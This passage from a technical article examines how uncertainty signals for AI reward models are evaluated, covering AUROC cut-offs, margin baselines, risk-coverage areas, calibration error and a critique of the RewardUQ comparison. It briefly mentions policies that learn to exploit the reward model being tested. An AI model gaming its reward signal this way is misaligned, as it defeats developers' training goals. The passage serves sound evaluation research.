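AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so doubling or squaring all of them would leave an AUROC of 0.77 unchanged. The ranking score in *RewardUQ*, by contrast, depends on how wide the confidence intervals are. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing signals with different units, but you can't infer from a high AUROC how large an error to expect at an uncertainty of 0.9.

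### Where to put the cut-off

The one-point cut-off was arbitrary. Here are the same eight cases with others:

| Gap that counts as an error | Number of errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Above 1 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Above 1.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Above 2 | 1 | 0.36 |

The same signal, with the same proxy, looks decent at one cut-off and worse than chance at another. Testers should therefore choose several cut-offs before they see the results, and report the AUROC and the number of errors at each. The last row is based on a single error, so it deserves very little weight. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) marks any AUROC with fewer than five pairs in the smaller class as based on too few pairs to interpret.

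With real data, the cut-off also changes which kind of error the test includes. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses that it had scored equally when rating them individually. Its accuracy was 66.3% on pairs with similar reference scores and 94.1% on pairs whose reference scores were far apart. A low cut-off therefore fills the test with errors on close pairs. A higher cut-off leaves fewer errors, but they are the ones a developer would worry about.

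Any cut-off also discards the size of the errors above it. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems whose mistakes differ in severity can have the same sequence of right and wrong answers, and so the same score on measures that use only that sequence. In the eight cases, E has the largest gap but only middling uncertainty. If A and E swapped gaps, the signal would clearly improve because the worst error would also be the most uncertain case, but the AUROC at a cut-off of 1 would still be 0.77.

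Spearman correlation, which Gleave and Irving used to compare the rankings by uncertainty and by error, does change with the swap, rising from 0.41 to 0.51 for the eight cases. It needs no cut-off, but it weights trivial gaps as heavily as serious ones. Ranking F's gap of 0.2 above H's gap of 0.1 counts as much as ranking E above A. If the proxy is accurate on most of the test set, the correlation mostly measures how well the signal orders trivial errors.

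Some studies compute Spearman correlation against a plain right-or-wrong label. In a large test set without tied uncertainties, that correlation is a rescaled AUROC:

$$\rho = (2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases that are errors. A perfect detector reaches a correlation of 0.79 when 30% of cases are errors, but only 0.24 when 2% are. A low correlation may therefore just mean that errors are rare.

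### Other quantities called AUROC

Papers on reward models also report AUROCs that do not measure the detection of reward-model errors. What an AUROC measures depends on which number ranks the cases and which cases count as positive.

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) improved a reward model's AUROC on mathematics benchmarks by up to 0.09. They ranked solutions by the reward score itself and treated correct solutions as positives. Frick and colleagues compute the same kind of area for the checkable answers in their benchmark. This AUROC measures how good the reward model is and involves no uncertainty signal. If a reward model scored every correct solution above every incorrect one, this AUROC would be 1, but the AUROC for detecting misordered pairs would be undefined because there would be no such pairs.

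(Even as a measure of reward models, this AUROC depends on details. Nath and colleagues scored one solution per problem, so a reward model could gain by giving higher scores to easy problems. Frick and colleagues first rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which removes most of that advantage.)

A second variant ranks inputs by the uncertainty signal, but the positives are inputs from a different dataset. The imaginary news detector from earlier would get an AUROC of 1 on this test, but its AUROC for errors is just under 0.5. It flags 49% of the errors and 50% of the correct judgements, and the AUROC of a binary signal is (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2.

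This substitution is common with image classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) proposes that anyone who wants to catch an image classifier's mistakes should use those mistakes as the labels.

The same substitution occurs with reward models, often without an AUROC. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests epistemic uncertainty by comparing its values on the chat section of RewardBench with those on five specialised datasets unlike the training data. We would expect a good epistemic signal to differ between these datasets, but a dataset classifier's output would differ too. Lou and colleagues ran one test of this kind and another that used the reward model's errors. In the first, average uncertainty was higher on arithmetic prompts than on ordinary ones. They chose arithmetic because language models are known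 to be bad at it, so errors are likely, but a higher average doesn't show that the signal ranks misjudged sums above correctly judged ones. In the second, they discarded uncertain cases from 2,000 held-out validation prompts, and accuracy on the rest went up.

A third confusion, which arises with ensembles, is treating an AUROC for predicting disagreement as a measure of error detection. *CUSP* (2026), which studies groups of models answering questions together, reports separate AUROCs for wrong answers and for disagreement, and warns against this interpretation. Ensemble variance should do very well at predicting disagreement because it is itself a measure of disagreement. Errors that the models share lower only its AUROC for wrong answers.

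### The margin as the first baseline

For pairs of responses, the baseline that takes the least compute is the margin between the reward model's two scores. A small margin predicts many wrong-order errors without any estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a flawless reward model's probabilities exactly match the population's preferences. Half of its test pairs have a margin of 0.2, half have a margin of 2, and one person votes on each pair. The votes contradict the model on 45% of the close pairs and 12% of the clear ones, or 28% overall. The test counts these contradictions as model errors, but they are all noise in the votes. Flagging the close pairs catches 79% of the contradictions and 38% of the agreements, for an AUROC of 0.70.

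An ensemble with an AUROC of 0.70 on human votes may be detecting only which pairs are close, so the evaluation should measure how much the uncertainty signal adds to the margin. One way is to fit two logistic regressions that predict errors on part of the test set, one from the margin alone and one from the margin and the uncertainty signal, and compare their AUROCs on the rest. Another is to sort the pairs into bins of nearly equal margin and compute the signal's AUROC within each bin, where the margin can no longer separate errors from correct cases. Clean gold labels remove the noise in the votes, but the comparison is still necessary because the proxy reverses close pairs more often than clear ones.

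Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, illustrate both why one might want more than the margin and how hard it is to prove that one has it. They trained a reward model that reads two responses together and outputs

$$p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi},$$

where $g$ is the raw preference for one response, $\phi$ is a vector of features of the pair, $\Sigma$ is a matrix computed from the training pairs, and $\lambda$ sets how much unfamiliarity counts. The uncertainty $u$ grows as the features move away from the training data. Xu and colleagues sent pairs with high $u$ to a slower, stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used $u$ rather than $g$ because they expected a better judge to help with gaps in the training data and to be little help where people simply disagree.

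On RewardBench, the reward model alone was 87.3% accurate. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 89.2%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 87.5%. When 42.5% of pairs were sent, accuracy was 91.6% with uncertainty-based selection and 89.1% with random selection. The uncertainty signal beats random choice, but so would sending the pairs with the smallest margins, and the main results don't include that comparison. The margin also partly reflects the uncertainty signal, because dividing by $u$ shrinks $p$ on unfamiliar pairs.

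Routing by subject alone might also have done well. On RM-Bench, a second benchmark, the judge was 36 percentage points more accurate than the reward model on mathematics but less than one point more accurate on safety, so a router that sent only mathematics prompts to the judge would also beat random choice there.

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several separate research traditions on image classifiers, under many kinds of change in the data. The best score overall was a simple baseline, the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class. For a reward model comparing two responses, that probability is $\sigma(|r(x,y)-r(x,y')|)$, which ranks pairs exactly as the margin does. Whether the margin would also perform best in a similar comparison on reward models is an open question.

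The margin between the two highest scores is a poor baseline when scores are coarse. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score each response from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and the top score was tied on 99% of prompts. The margin was zero on all of those prompts, so it could not rank them against each other. Reward models that output a real number rarely have this problem.

### Removing the most uncertain cases

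Developers often use uncertainty to discard cases. For example, Lou and colleagues trained language models on only the lower-uncertainty half of the pairs ranked by their reward model. The natural measure for this use is the error rate among the remaining cases.

Coverage is the share of cases kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. With a cut-off of 1, the error rate across all eight cases is 37.5%. Removing A lowers it to 29%, and then removing B, which was correct, raises it to 33%. Removing C and D as well lowers it to 25%, because E is the only error among the four cases left. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

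Lou and colleagues instead plot accuracy against the uncertainty threshold. This is enough to show that a signal is informative, but it is less useful for comparing signals, because a threshold of 10 might keep 90% of cases under one signal and 20% under another.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, averages the risk over all coverages. With $n$ cases sorted from least to most uncertain and $e_j = 1$ for an error in position $j$,

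$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j .$$

The area for the eight cases is 0.20, averaged over the two ways of ordering the tied cases. A random ranking would average 0.375, and a perfect one would reach 0.10. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports the Prediction Rejection Ratio alongside AUROC. This ratio rescales an area like this so that random ranking gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 1, and it is 0.64 for these cases.

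Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure of failure detection because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), written two years later by a team that included several of the same researchers, shows that AURC puts excessive weight on high-confidence errors. An error in the first position counts in all $n$ averages, and the early averages divide it by a small $k$. With 1,000 cases, it adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

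A handful of confident errors can decide which uncertainty signal looks best. This is a particular problem when reward models are tested on human votes, because one careless vote on an easy pair can make a confident, correct judgment count as an error.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all $n$ cases at every step instead of by the $k$ that remain. An error in the first position then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. The resulting area, AUGRC, has a simple interpretation if there are no ties. Draw two cases at random. AUGRC is the probability that the first is an error and has lower uncertainty than the second. The second case is either correct or another error, so with accuracy $a$,

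$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2 .$$

A lower AUGRC is better. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed their ranking on five of the datasets. AUGRC also works with any non-negative measure of error, so a tester with gold scores can use the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score directly, without choosing a cut-off for what counts as an error.

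### Comparing signals from different reward models

AUROC depends on which errors the reward model makes, so it can rise because the reward model got worse. Suppose model 1 makes 100 subtle errors on 1,000 pairs, and its uncertainty signal detects them with an AUROC of 0.60. Model 2 makes the same 100 errors and another 100 blatant ones on gibberish, which its signal detects with an AUROC of 0.95. If its signal still scores 0.60 on the subtle errors, model 2's overall AUROC is the average, 0.775. Model 2 then ranks far above model 1 on AUROC, although it makes twice as many errors and its signal is no better at finding the subtle ones. AUGRC, where lower is better, ranks model 1 first, with 0.041 against 0.056 for model 2.

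Jaeger and colleagues point out that any method that alters the classifier also changes which predictions are errors, so it is effectively scored on its own test set. Many uncertainty methods for reward models alter the reward model. Lou and colleagues trained theirs in two ways and used the maximum-likelihood version in the uncertainty experiments because its uncertainty estimates were better, but it scored 91.7 on RewardBench against 92.9 for the other version. Xu and colleagues checked that their uncertainty layer barely changed overall accuracy (87.3% with it and 87.7% without). This is reassuring, but two models with equal accuracy can still be wrong about different pairs.

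The best solution is to fix one proxy reward model, list its errors once, and test how well each signal predicts those errors. The margin and the last-layer distance can be computed from the proxy itself. An ensemble can be trained separately and used only for its disagreement, leaving the proxy's scores unchanged. Some signals can't be separated from their reward models, such as a variance head trained together with the scores. In that case, testers can report each model's accuracy and AUGRC, and recompute AUROC on the pairs where the two models are both right or both wrong.

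### From a ranking to usable flags

A developer who wants to act on individual flags needs to know what fraction of them are real errors. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it is unaffected by how common errors are.

Suppose a threshold catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct cases. If the uncertainties of errors and correct cases follow normal distributions of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, higher than any of the published figures below. Now apply it to 1,000 cases:

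| | 30% are errors | 2% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 240 of 300 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 140 of 700 | 196 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are errors (precision) | 63% | 8% |

For precision to reach 63% in the second column with 80% of errors caught, false alarms would have to fall below 1% of correct cases. Error rates vary this much in practice. Xu and colleagues' reward model was wrong on 46% of the coding pairs in RM-Bench and 9% of the safety pairs. With the detection and false-alarm rates above, 77% of the flags on coding pairs would be real errors, compared with 28% on safety pairs.

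Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what the developer does with flagged responses. Sending them to a stronger judge may be worthwhile, since 212 calls would catch 16 of the 20 errors, while 212 random calls would catch about four. Discarding them from training would remove 196 sound judgements along with the 16 bad ones.

For rare errors, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) prefers AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against the share of errors caught. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) reports AUPRC, AUROC, and the error rate after discarding the most uncertain 20% of cases. AUPRC is hard to interpret without the original error rate, because a random signal scores about 0.30 when 30% of cases are errors and 0.02 when 2% are.

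### Published figures

Error-detection AUROCs for ordinary reward models, which give each response a single score, appear to be missing from the work of 2025 and 2026. There are some for language models used as judges. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, measured how well a judge's confidence separates the pairs on which it agrees with human labels from those on which it doesn't. These are their results with Llama3-70B as the judge:

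| Dataset | Judge's own probability | Simulated annotators | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The judge's probability for the response it prefers serves as the margin. The "simulated annotators" method resembles an ensemble. It shows the judge five different sets of example preferences and averages the resulting probabilities. Across the three judges in the full results, this never raised AUROC by more than 0.02 over the plain probability on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena or TL;DR, and on Chatbot Arena it was slightly worse for two of the judges. The gain was substantial, at 0.07 to 0.10, only on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. Comparing the method only with 0.5 would hide this difference, because by that standard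 it looks informative on all four datasets.

The trained estimator does better everywhere, but Jin and colleagues trained it on about 3,000 additional examples for each dataset. It could learn what the judge gets wrong on that kind of data, so its results don't show how well it would do on new kinds of data. All of these figures also treat human labels as the truth, and label noise keeps even an ideal signal from scoring 1.

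Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough AUROC estimate for a trained reward model. They report rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy with p-values below $10^{-29}$ on RewardBench and $10^{-136}$ on RM-Bench, which contain 2,985 and 11,943 pairs. With samples this large, the correlations are only about 0.2 in size, if the p-values are close to the stated bounds and treat each pair as one observation. At error rates of 13% and 32%, the conversion formula gives AUROCs of roughly 0.68 and 0.64. Both benchmarks mix several kinds of task, so some of this above-chance performance could come from recognising the harder kinds.

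*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examines 12 errors that the rating model Jev Choice made on the ELLIPSE dataset with a confidence of 0.89 to 0.95, the kind of error a confidence score is least likely to catch. Three language-model judges gave 36 verdicts on the same cases, and 33 of them repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 18 expected if the judges erred independently. Disagreement between these models would have exposed few of the 12 errors.

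## Reading calibration curves and confidence intervals

AUROC doesn't measure the size of an uncertainty, but some uses depend on it. Hahami and colleagues show that when the uncertainty about a reward follows a normal distribution, a cautious developer should optimise the mean score minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Doubling every $\sigma$ leaves the AUROC unchanged but quadruples the amount subtracted. Developers who use uncertainties this way need them to be calibrated. Events given a probability of 80% should happen about 80% of the time, and an interval should be wide enough to contain the true value.

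### Building the curve

A calibration curve shows whether the reward model's preference probabilities match how often its preferences are correct. Suppose we have 1,000 pairs of responses for which the better response is known. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the model's probability that the higher-scoring response is better. We sort the pairs into bins by that probability, then compare the average probability in each bin with how often the higher-scoring response was better.

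| Bin | Pairs | Average probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

The curve plots the share right against the average probability, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's points all lie below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve as the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

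$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{right}(B_m) - \mathrm{stated}(B_m)\big|.$$

The ECE here is 0.057, and some of that is due to chance. With 100 pairs in the last bin, the share the model ranks correctly has a standard error of about three percentage points. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, these chance deviations add up instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set.

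### Entering each pair in both orders

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. With that ordering, the first response wins every time, so a calibration curve for the probability that the first response beats the second shows a 100% win rate at every predicted probability.

Suppose a reward model gives the response it scores higher a 70% chance of winning on every pair, and is right on 70 pairs out of 100. The model is perfectly calibrated. But binning the pairs by the probability it gives the chosen response puts 70 pairs at 70% and the other 30 at 30%. The chosen response wins by definition, so the win rate is 100% in both bins, the gaps are 30 and 70 points, and the ECE is 0.42.

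The remedy is to enter each pair a second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. The 70% bin then holds the 70 chosen responses that the model favoured and the 30 rejected responses that it favoured, and 70% of them are winners. *RewardUQ* computes all its calibration measures this way. The resulting curve is symmetric about its centre, and overconfidence makes it flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. (The second copy of a pair adds no information, so a tester should still count 1,000 pairs when working out standard errors.)

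*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always stores the preferred item second, and gives this as the reason its diagrams cover only half the probability range. Half the range is enough if the plot shows the model's confidence in the item it scores higher against how often the model is right, as in the table above, because the other half is a mirror image.

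### Calibrated but unable to find errors

A reward model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it is equally confident in its errors and its correct judgements. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies process reward models, points out that binned measures can favour such a model, because returning the dataset's average for every input puts everything in one bin and gets a perfect score.

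The Brier score and the log loss are harder to satisfy this way. If $p_i$ is the probability given to the response that people preferred in pair $i$, they are

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i (1-p_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac1n\sum_i \log p_i .$$

The Brier score and log loss don't require bins, and counting each pair twice doesn't change either score. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score only by predicting the true probability. Lower is better for both, and a model that always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69.

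Three reward models are each right on 70% of pairs. The second is right on 85% of one half and 55% of the other, and assigns those probabilities to its choices. The third makes the same choices as the second but adds ten percentage points to every probability.

| Probabilities given | ECE | AUROC for errors | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every pair | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
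| 85% on half, 55% on half | 0 | 0.68 | 0.188 | 0.56 |
| 95% on half, 65% on half | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.198 | 0.60 |

The Brier score distinguishes all three models, whereas ECE doesn't distinguish the first from the second, or AUROC the second from the third. But the Brier score combines calibration error with the variation in outcomes within each bin. When all the predictions in a bin are identical, it equals the average squared gap between the prediction and $a$, the share right in the bin, plus the average of $a(1-a)$. The third model's score of 0.198 is 0.010 from poor calibration and 0.188 from the mix of right and wrong pairs within bins. Its score is better than the first model's, even though it is much worse calibrated.

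All of these measures use only the preference probability, which depends on the margin, so they don't test ensemble disagreement or any other separate uncertainty signal. Gleave and Irving's ensembles could therefore be well calibrated on average even though their variance was a poor indicator of where they were wrong.

Ranking results can also be mistaken for evidence of calibration. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* credits its "calibrated uncertainty estimates" with cutting the mean absolute error on the most confident half of the samples from 0.052 to 0.016. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would leave the same samples in that half, so the comparison tests ranking and can't show calibration.

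### Two datasets that cancel

Suppose a test set is half chat pairs and half code pairs, and a reward model assigns 80% probability to the higher-scoring response in every pair. The model is right on 90% of the chat pairs and 70% of the code pairs, which averages to 80%, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The ECE on each half is 0.10, because the model is underconfident on chat and overconfident on code. A developer who relies on the pooled curve when using the model on code will expect a 20% error rate but get 30%.

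The pooled result also depends on the mix of sources. With nine code pairs for every chat pair, the same model would be right on 72% of all pairs and look overconfident. A calibration curve therefore describes a reward model on a particular test set. To check whether the model stays calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, testers need a separate curve for each source, or at least an ECE computed within each source before averaging.

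Accuracy also affects ECE. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four candidate responses and a formula converts the scores into a probability that each one is the best. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate as well, though the correlation was imperfect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.267 for a baseline with 69.6% accuracy on the original RewardBench, and 0.052 for its best model, which reaches 90.9%. A model that always claims certainty has an ECE equal to its error rate, and that would fall from 0.30 to 0.09 between these two accuracies with no improvement in how the model states its confidence. (The paper groups ratings into bad, normal and good before computing ECE, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.)

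### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

The largest direct comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models comes from ETH Zurich. The team behind *RewardUQ* argued that most earlier studies had adopted a single method and judged it by its effect on later training, which left the methods themselves poorly understood. They compared four:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Underlying language model |
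|---|---|---|
| MLP heads | Spread of 20 small networks that read the same embedding | Frozen |
| LoRA adapters | Spread of eight versions of the model, each with its own small set of added weights | Adapted |
| Dropout | Spread over 20 random maskings of the embedding | Fine-tuned |
| Bayesian linear head | Distance of the embedding from the training comparisons | Frozen |

The dropout method trains a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original policy.

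The Bayesian head resembles the last-layer distance described earlier, but its matrix sums over the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings. It ignores the preference labels too, because reversing a preference only flips the sign of a difference, and the sign cancels in the matrix. The full formula would give more weight to close comparisons, but the team left those weights out because active learning would require recalculating them for the whole dataset at every update.

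The team started from the general-purpose Qwen3 language models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods needed more compute to train, so the team ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

They chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. They first rejected poorly calibrated settings, meaning those with an ECE above 0.05, or above 0.01 on a similar measure for intervals. From the rest, they took the setting that did best on a ranking score they had devised. To check that the results did not depend on one dataset, they also trained every method on two others, with 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. All the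 final tests used RewardBench.

### Calibration of the intervals

Each method in *RewardUQ* gives a response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which become an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$. ($\beta$ here is just a multiplier for the width.) For a pair of responses, the highest plausible preference probability comes from the top of one interval and the bottom of the other:

$$\overline{p} = \sigma\big((r+\beta u) - (r'-\beta u')\big), \qquad \underline{p} = \sigma\big((r-\beta u) - (r'+\beta u')\big).$$

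If the scores are 1.0 and 0.2 and each interval extends 0.3 either way, the predicted probability is 69% and the bounds are 55% and 80%.

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) penalises a confidence bound only when the true win rate falls outside it. Suppose a reward model gives the first response a 69% chance of winning, with a lower bound of 55%. If the first response wins 60% of the time on such pairs, ECE counts an error of nine points, but EBCE counts none because 60% is above the lower bound. If it wins only 50% of the time, EBCE counts five points. Swapping the two responses turns a lower bound that is too high into an upper bound that is too low, so both kinds of error give the same total and one number covers both.

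A low EBCE is easy to get. Very wide intervals have an EBCE of zero, and zero-width intervals also do reasonably well. When the width is zero, both bounds equal the prediction. If the test set includes each pair in both orders, every overestimate has a matching underestimate, so EBCE is exactly half of ECE. A reward model with an ECE below 0.1 and no uncertainty estimate would therefore have an EBCE below 0.05.

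*RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01 for every method plotted on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. The smaller model's probabilities clustered around 50%, and it was slightly overconfident when they were further from 50%. Across all configurations, EBCE was typically below 0.04, but it spiked sharply for the MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. (The project page gives the 0.04 limit without mentioning this exception.) The low EBCE values show that the bounds were rarely violated, but not that the intervals were wider where the reward model was wrong, since widening every interval by the same amount would also lower EBCE.

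### What the ranking score rewards

The ranking score in *RewardUQ* comes closer to testing error detection. It combines the counts of right and wrong predictions whose intervals overlap ("unconfident") or don't ("confident"). One of the paper's worked examples has these counts:

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | CT = 40 | UT = 60 |
| Wrong | CF = 2 | UF = 8 |

With $T = CT+UT$ and $F = CF+UF$, the score is

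$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}.$$

The team wanted a score that penalises confident mistakes, which mislead, and rewards confident correct predictions, which are useful for picking reliable training data and guiding active learning.

At $\alpha = 0$ the score is $40/100 - 2/10 = 0.2$. Now treat "unconfident" as an error flag. It catches 8 of the 10 errors (80%) and wrongly flags 60 of the 100 correct predictions (60%). The difference, 0.2, is Youden's index, a standard summary of a yes-or-no test, and it always equals $\mathrm{RS}_0$:

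$$\frac{UF}{F} - \frac{UT}{T} = \Big(1-\frac{CF}{F}\Big) - \Big(1-\frac{CT}{T}\Big) = \mathrm{RS}_0 .$$

The paper describes the two only as "conceptually related" because it defines Youden's index with the usual positive and negative classes, rather than treating errors as the class to detect. By the earlier formula for a binary signal, an $\mathrm{RS}_0$ of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of $(1+0.2)/2 = 0.6$.

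The team rejected $\alpha=0$ because it ignores accuracy. A model with counts of 42, 63, 1 and 4 also scores 0.2, although it is right 95% of the time and the first model 91%. They rejected $\alpha=1$, where the score is $(CT-CF)/n$, because it focuses too much on accuracy. With intervals of zero width, this score is twice the accuracy minus one. It also treats right and wrong unconfident predictions alike, so swapping the 60 and the 8 in the table leaves it at 0.35 while accuracy falls from 91% to 44%. They chose $\alpha=0.2$ as a balance between the two.

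That choice makes the score hard to interpret as a test of uncertainty, because a model can raise it just by being more accurate. If every interval has zero width, every prediction is confident (barring exact ties) and there is no uncertainty signal. $\mathrm{RS}_0$ is then zero regardless of accuracy, but $\mathrm{RS}_{0.2}$ is 0.24 for a model right on 70% of pairs and 0.62 for one right on 90%.

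The margin also contributes. Two intervals fail to overlap when

$$|r-r'| > \beta(u+u').$$

If $u$ is the same for every response, the right-hand side is constant and "confident" means only that the margin is large. The second model in the earlier table has margins of about 1.7 on the half where it is right 85% of the time and 0.2 on the other half. If every score has an interval of plus or minus 0.5, the first half is confident and the second isn't, so $\mathrm{RS}_0$ is 0.36 even though the uncertainty is the same everywhere. The fair baseline for an uncertainty method, which the published comparison omits, is therefore the same reward model with intervals of constant width, chosen so that the same number of predictions count as confident.

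The ranking score also depends on the multiplier $\beta$, which the team set to 2 for the MLP heads and dropout and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Changing $\beta$ moves the boundary between confident and unconfident without changing which responses have higher estimated uncertainty. Sweeping $\beta$ over its whole range and computing the AUROC of $(u+u')/|r-r'|$ would remove the need to choose a value.

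Finally, a signal can get a good ranking score by recognising the type of task. RewardBench has four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The team computed the counts and calibration errors within each category and averaged them, so overconfidence on safety can't cancel underconfidence on reasoning in the reported ECE. But they calculated the ranking score last, from the averaged rates. Imagine just two categories, with 95% accuracy on one and 60% on the other, and a signal that is confident about everything in the first and nothing in the second. $\mathrm{RS}_0$ is zero within each category, because the signal can't tell right from wrong in either. From the averaged rates it is

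$$\frac{0.475}{0.775} - \frac{0.025}{0.225} = 0.50,$$

which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

### Which method won

The Bayesian linear head got the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the MLP heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The team declined to recommend either type of head outright.

The starting model mattered more than the method. Two of the methods freeze the language model, so they depend entirely on its embeddings, and they gained the most from starting with a Skywork reward model. On the general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the language model. Most earlier work had started from general-purpose models, so the team concluded that earlier work could have done better with a different starting model.

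This is good advice for building a reward model, but it's weaker evidence about uncertainty. The Skywork models had already learned from 26 million preference pairs, and the paper reports that they raised both accuracy and the rate of confident correct predictions. As the zero-width example shows, a rise in accuracy alone can raise $\mathrm{RS}_{0.2}$ substantially. Reporting $\mathrm{RS}_0$ next to it would show how much of the gain came from better flags.

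Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew larger. The team attribute this to greater overconfidence, because confident errors did not fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose.

They left out reinforcement learning because fine-tuning a policy adds many confounding choices, and they wanted to measure the uncertainty estimates separately from these. They also argue that finding good signals in isolation is a more reliable foundation than costly end-to-end experiments, but acknowledge that their ranking score may not capture everything that matters in later use. Leaving out reinforcement learning makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means that all the test responses come from a fixed benchmark, and none come from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model being tested.

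### A variance head has no fixed scale

The four methods above estimate uncertainty from a spread of models or a distance. A variance head outputs it directly, and this makes its calibration harder to read. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a reward model that gives each response a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is meant to reflect how much people disagree about it. The probability of preferring one response to another is

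$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r'}{\sqrt{s^2+s'^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by ten changes nothing in this formula. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give 92%, and so do means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. No amount of comparison data can tell the two versions apart, and they have identical calibration curves, Brier scores and log losses.

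They can still produce different policies. Suppose one response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With the penalty of Hahami and colleagues and $\beta=1$, the first scores 1.5 and the second 0.875. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by ten changes the scores to −30 and −2.5, so the second response now ranks higher.

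Multiplying every response's uncertainty $s$ by the same number would not change the ranking by $s$, so the AUROC would stay the same. But reward models compare responses to the same prompt, so by the same argument the multiplier could differ between prompts. Even the order of the uncertainties across prompts would then be partly arbitrary.

Fang and colleagues also found that $r$ and $s$ were strongly correlated in a model trained only on comparisons. Testing such a variance head partly tests the reward score itself, so a tester should check that $s$ predicts errors among responses with similar scores.

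Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no "anchor" labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal quantiles of the two probabilities of exceeding them, then

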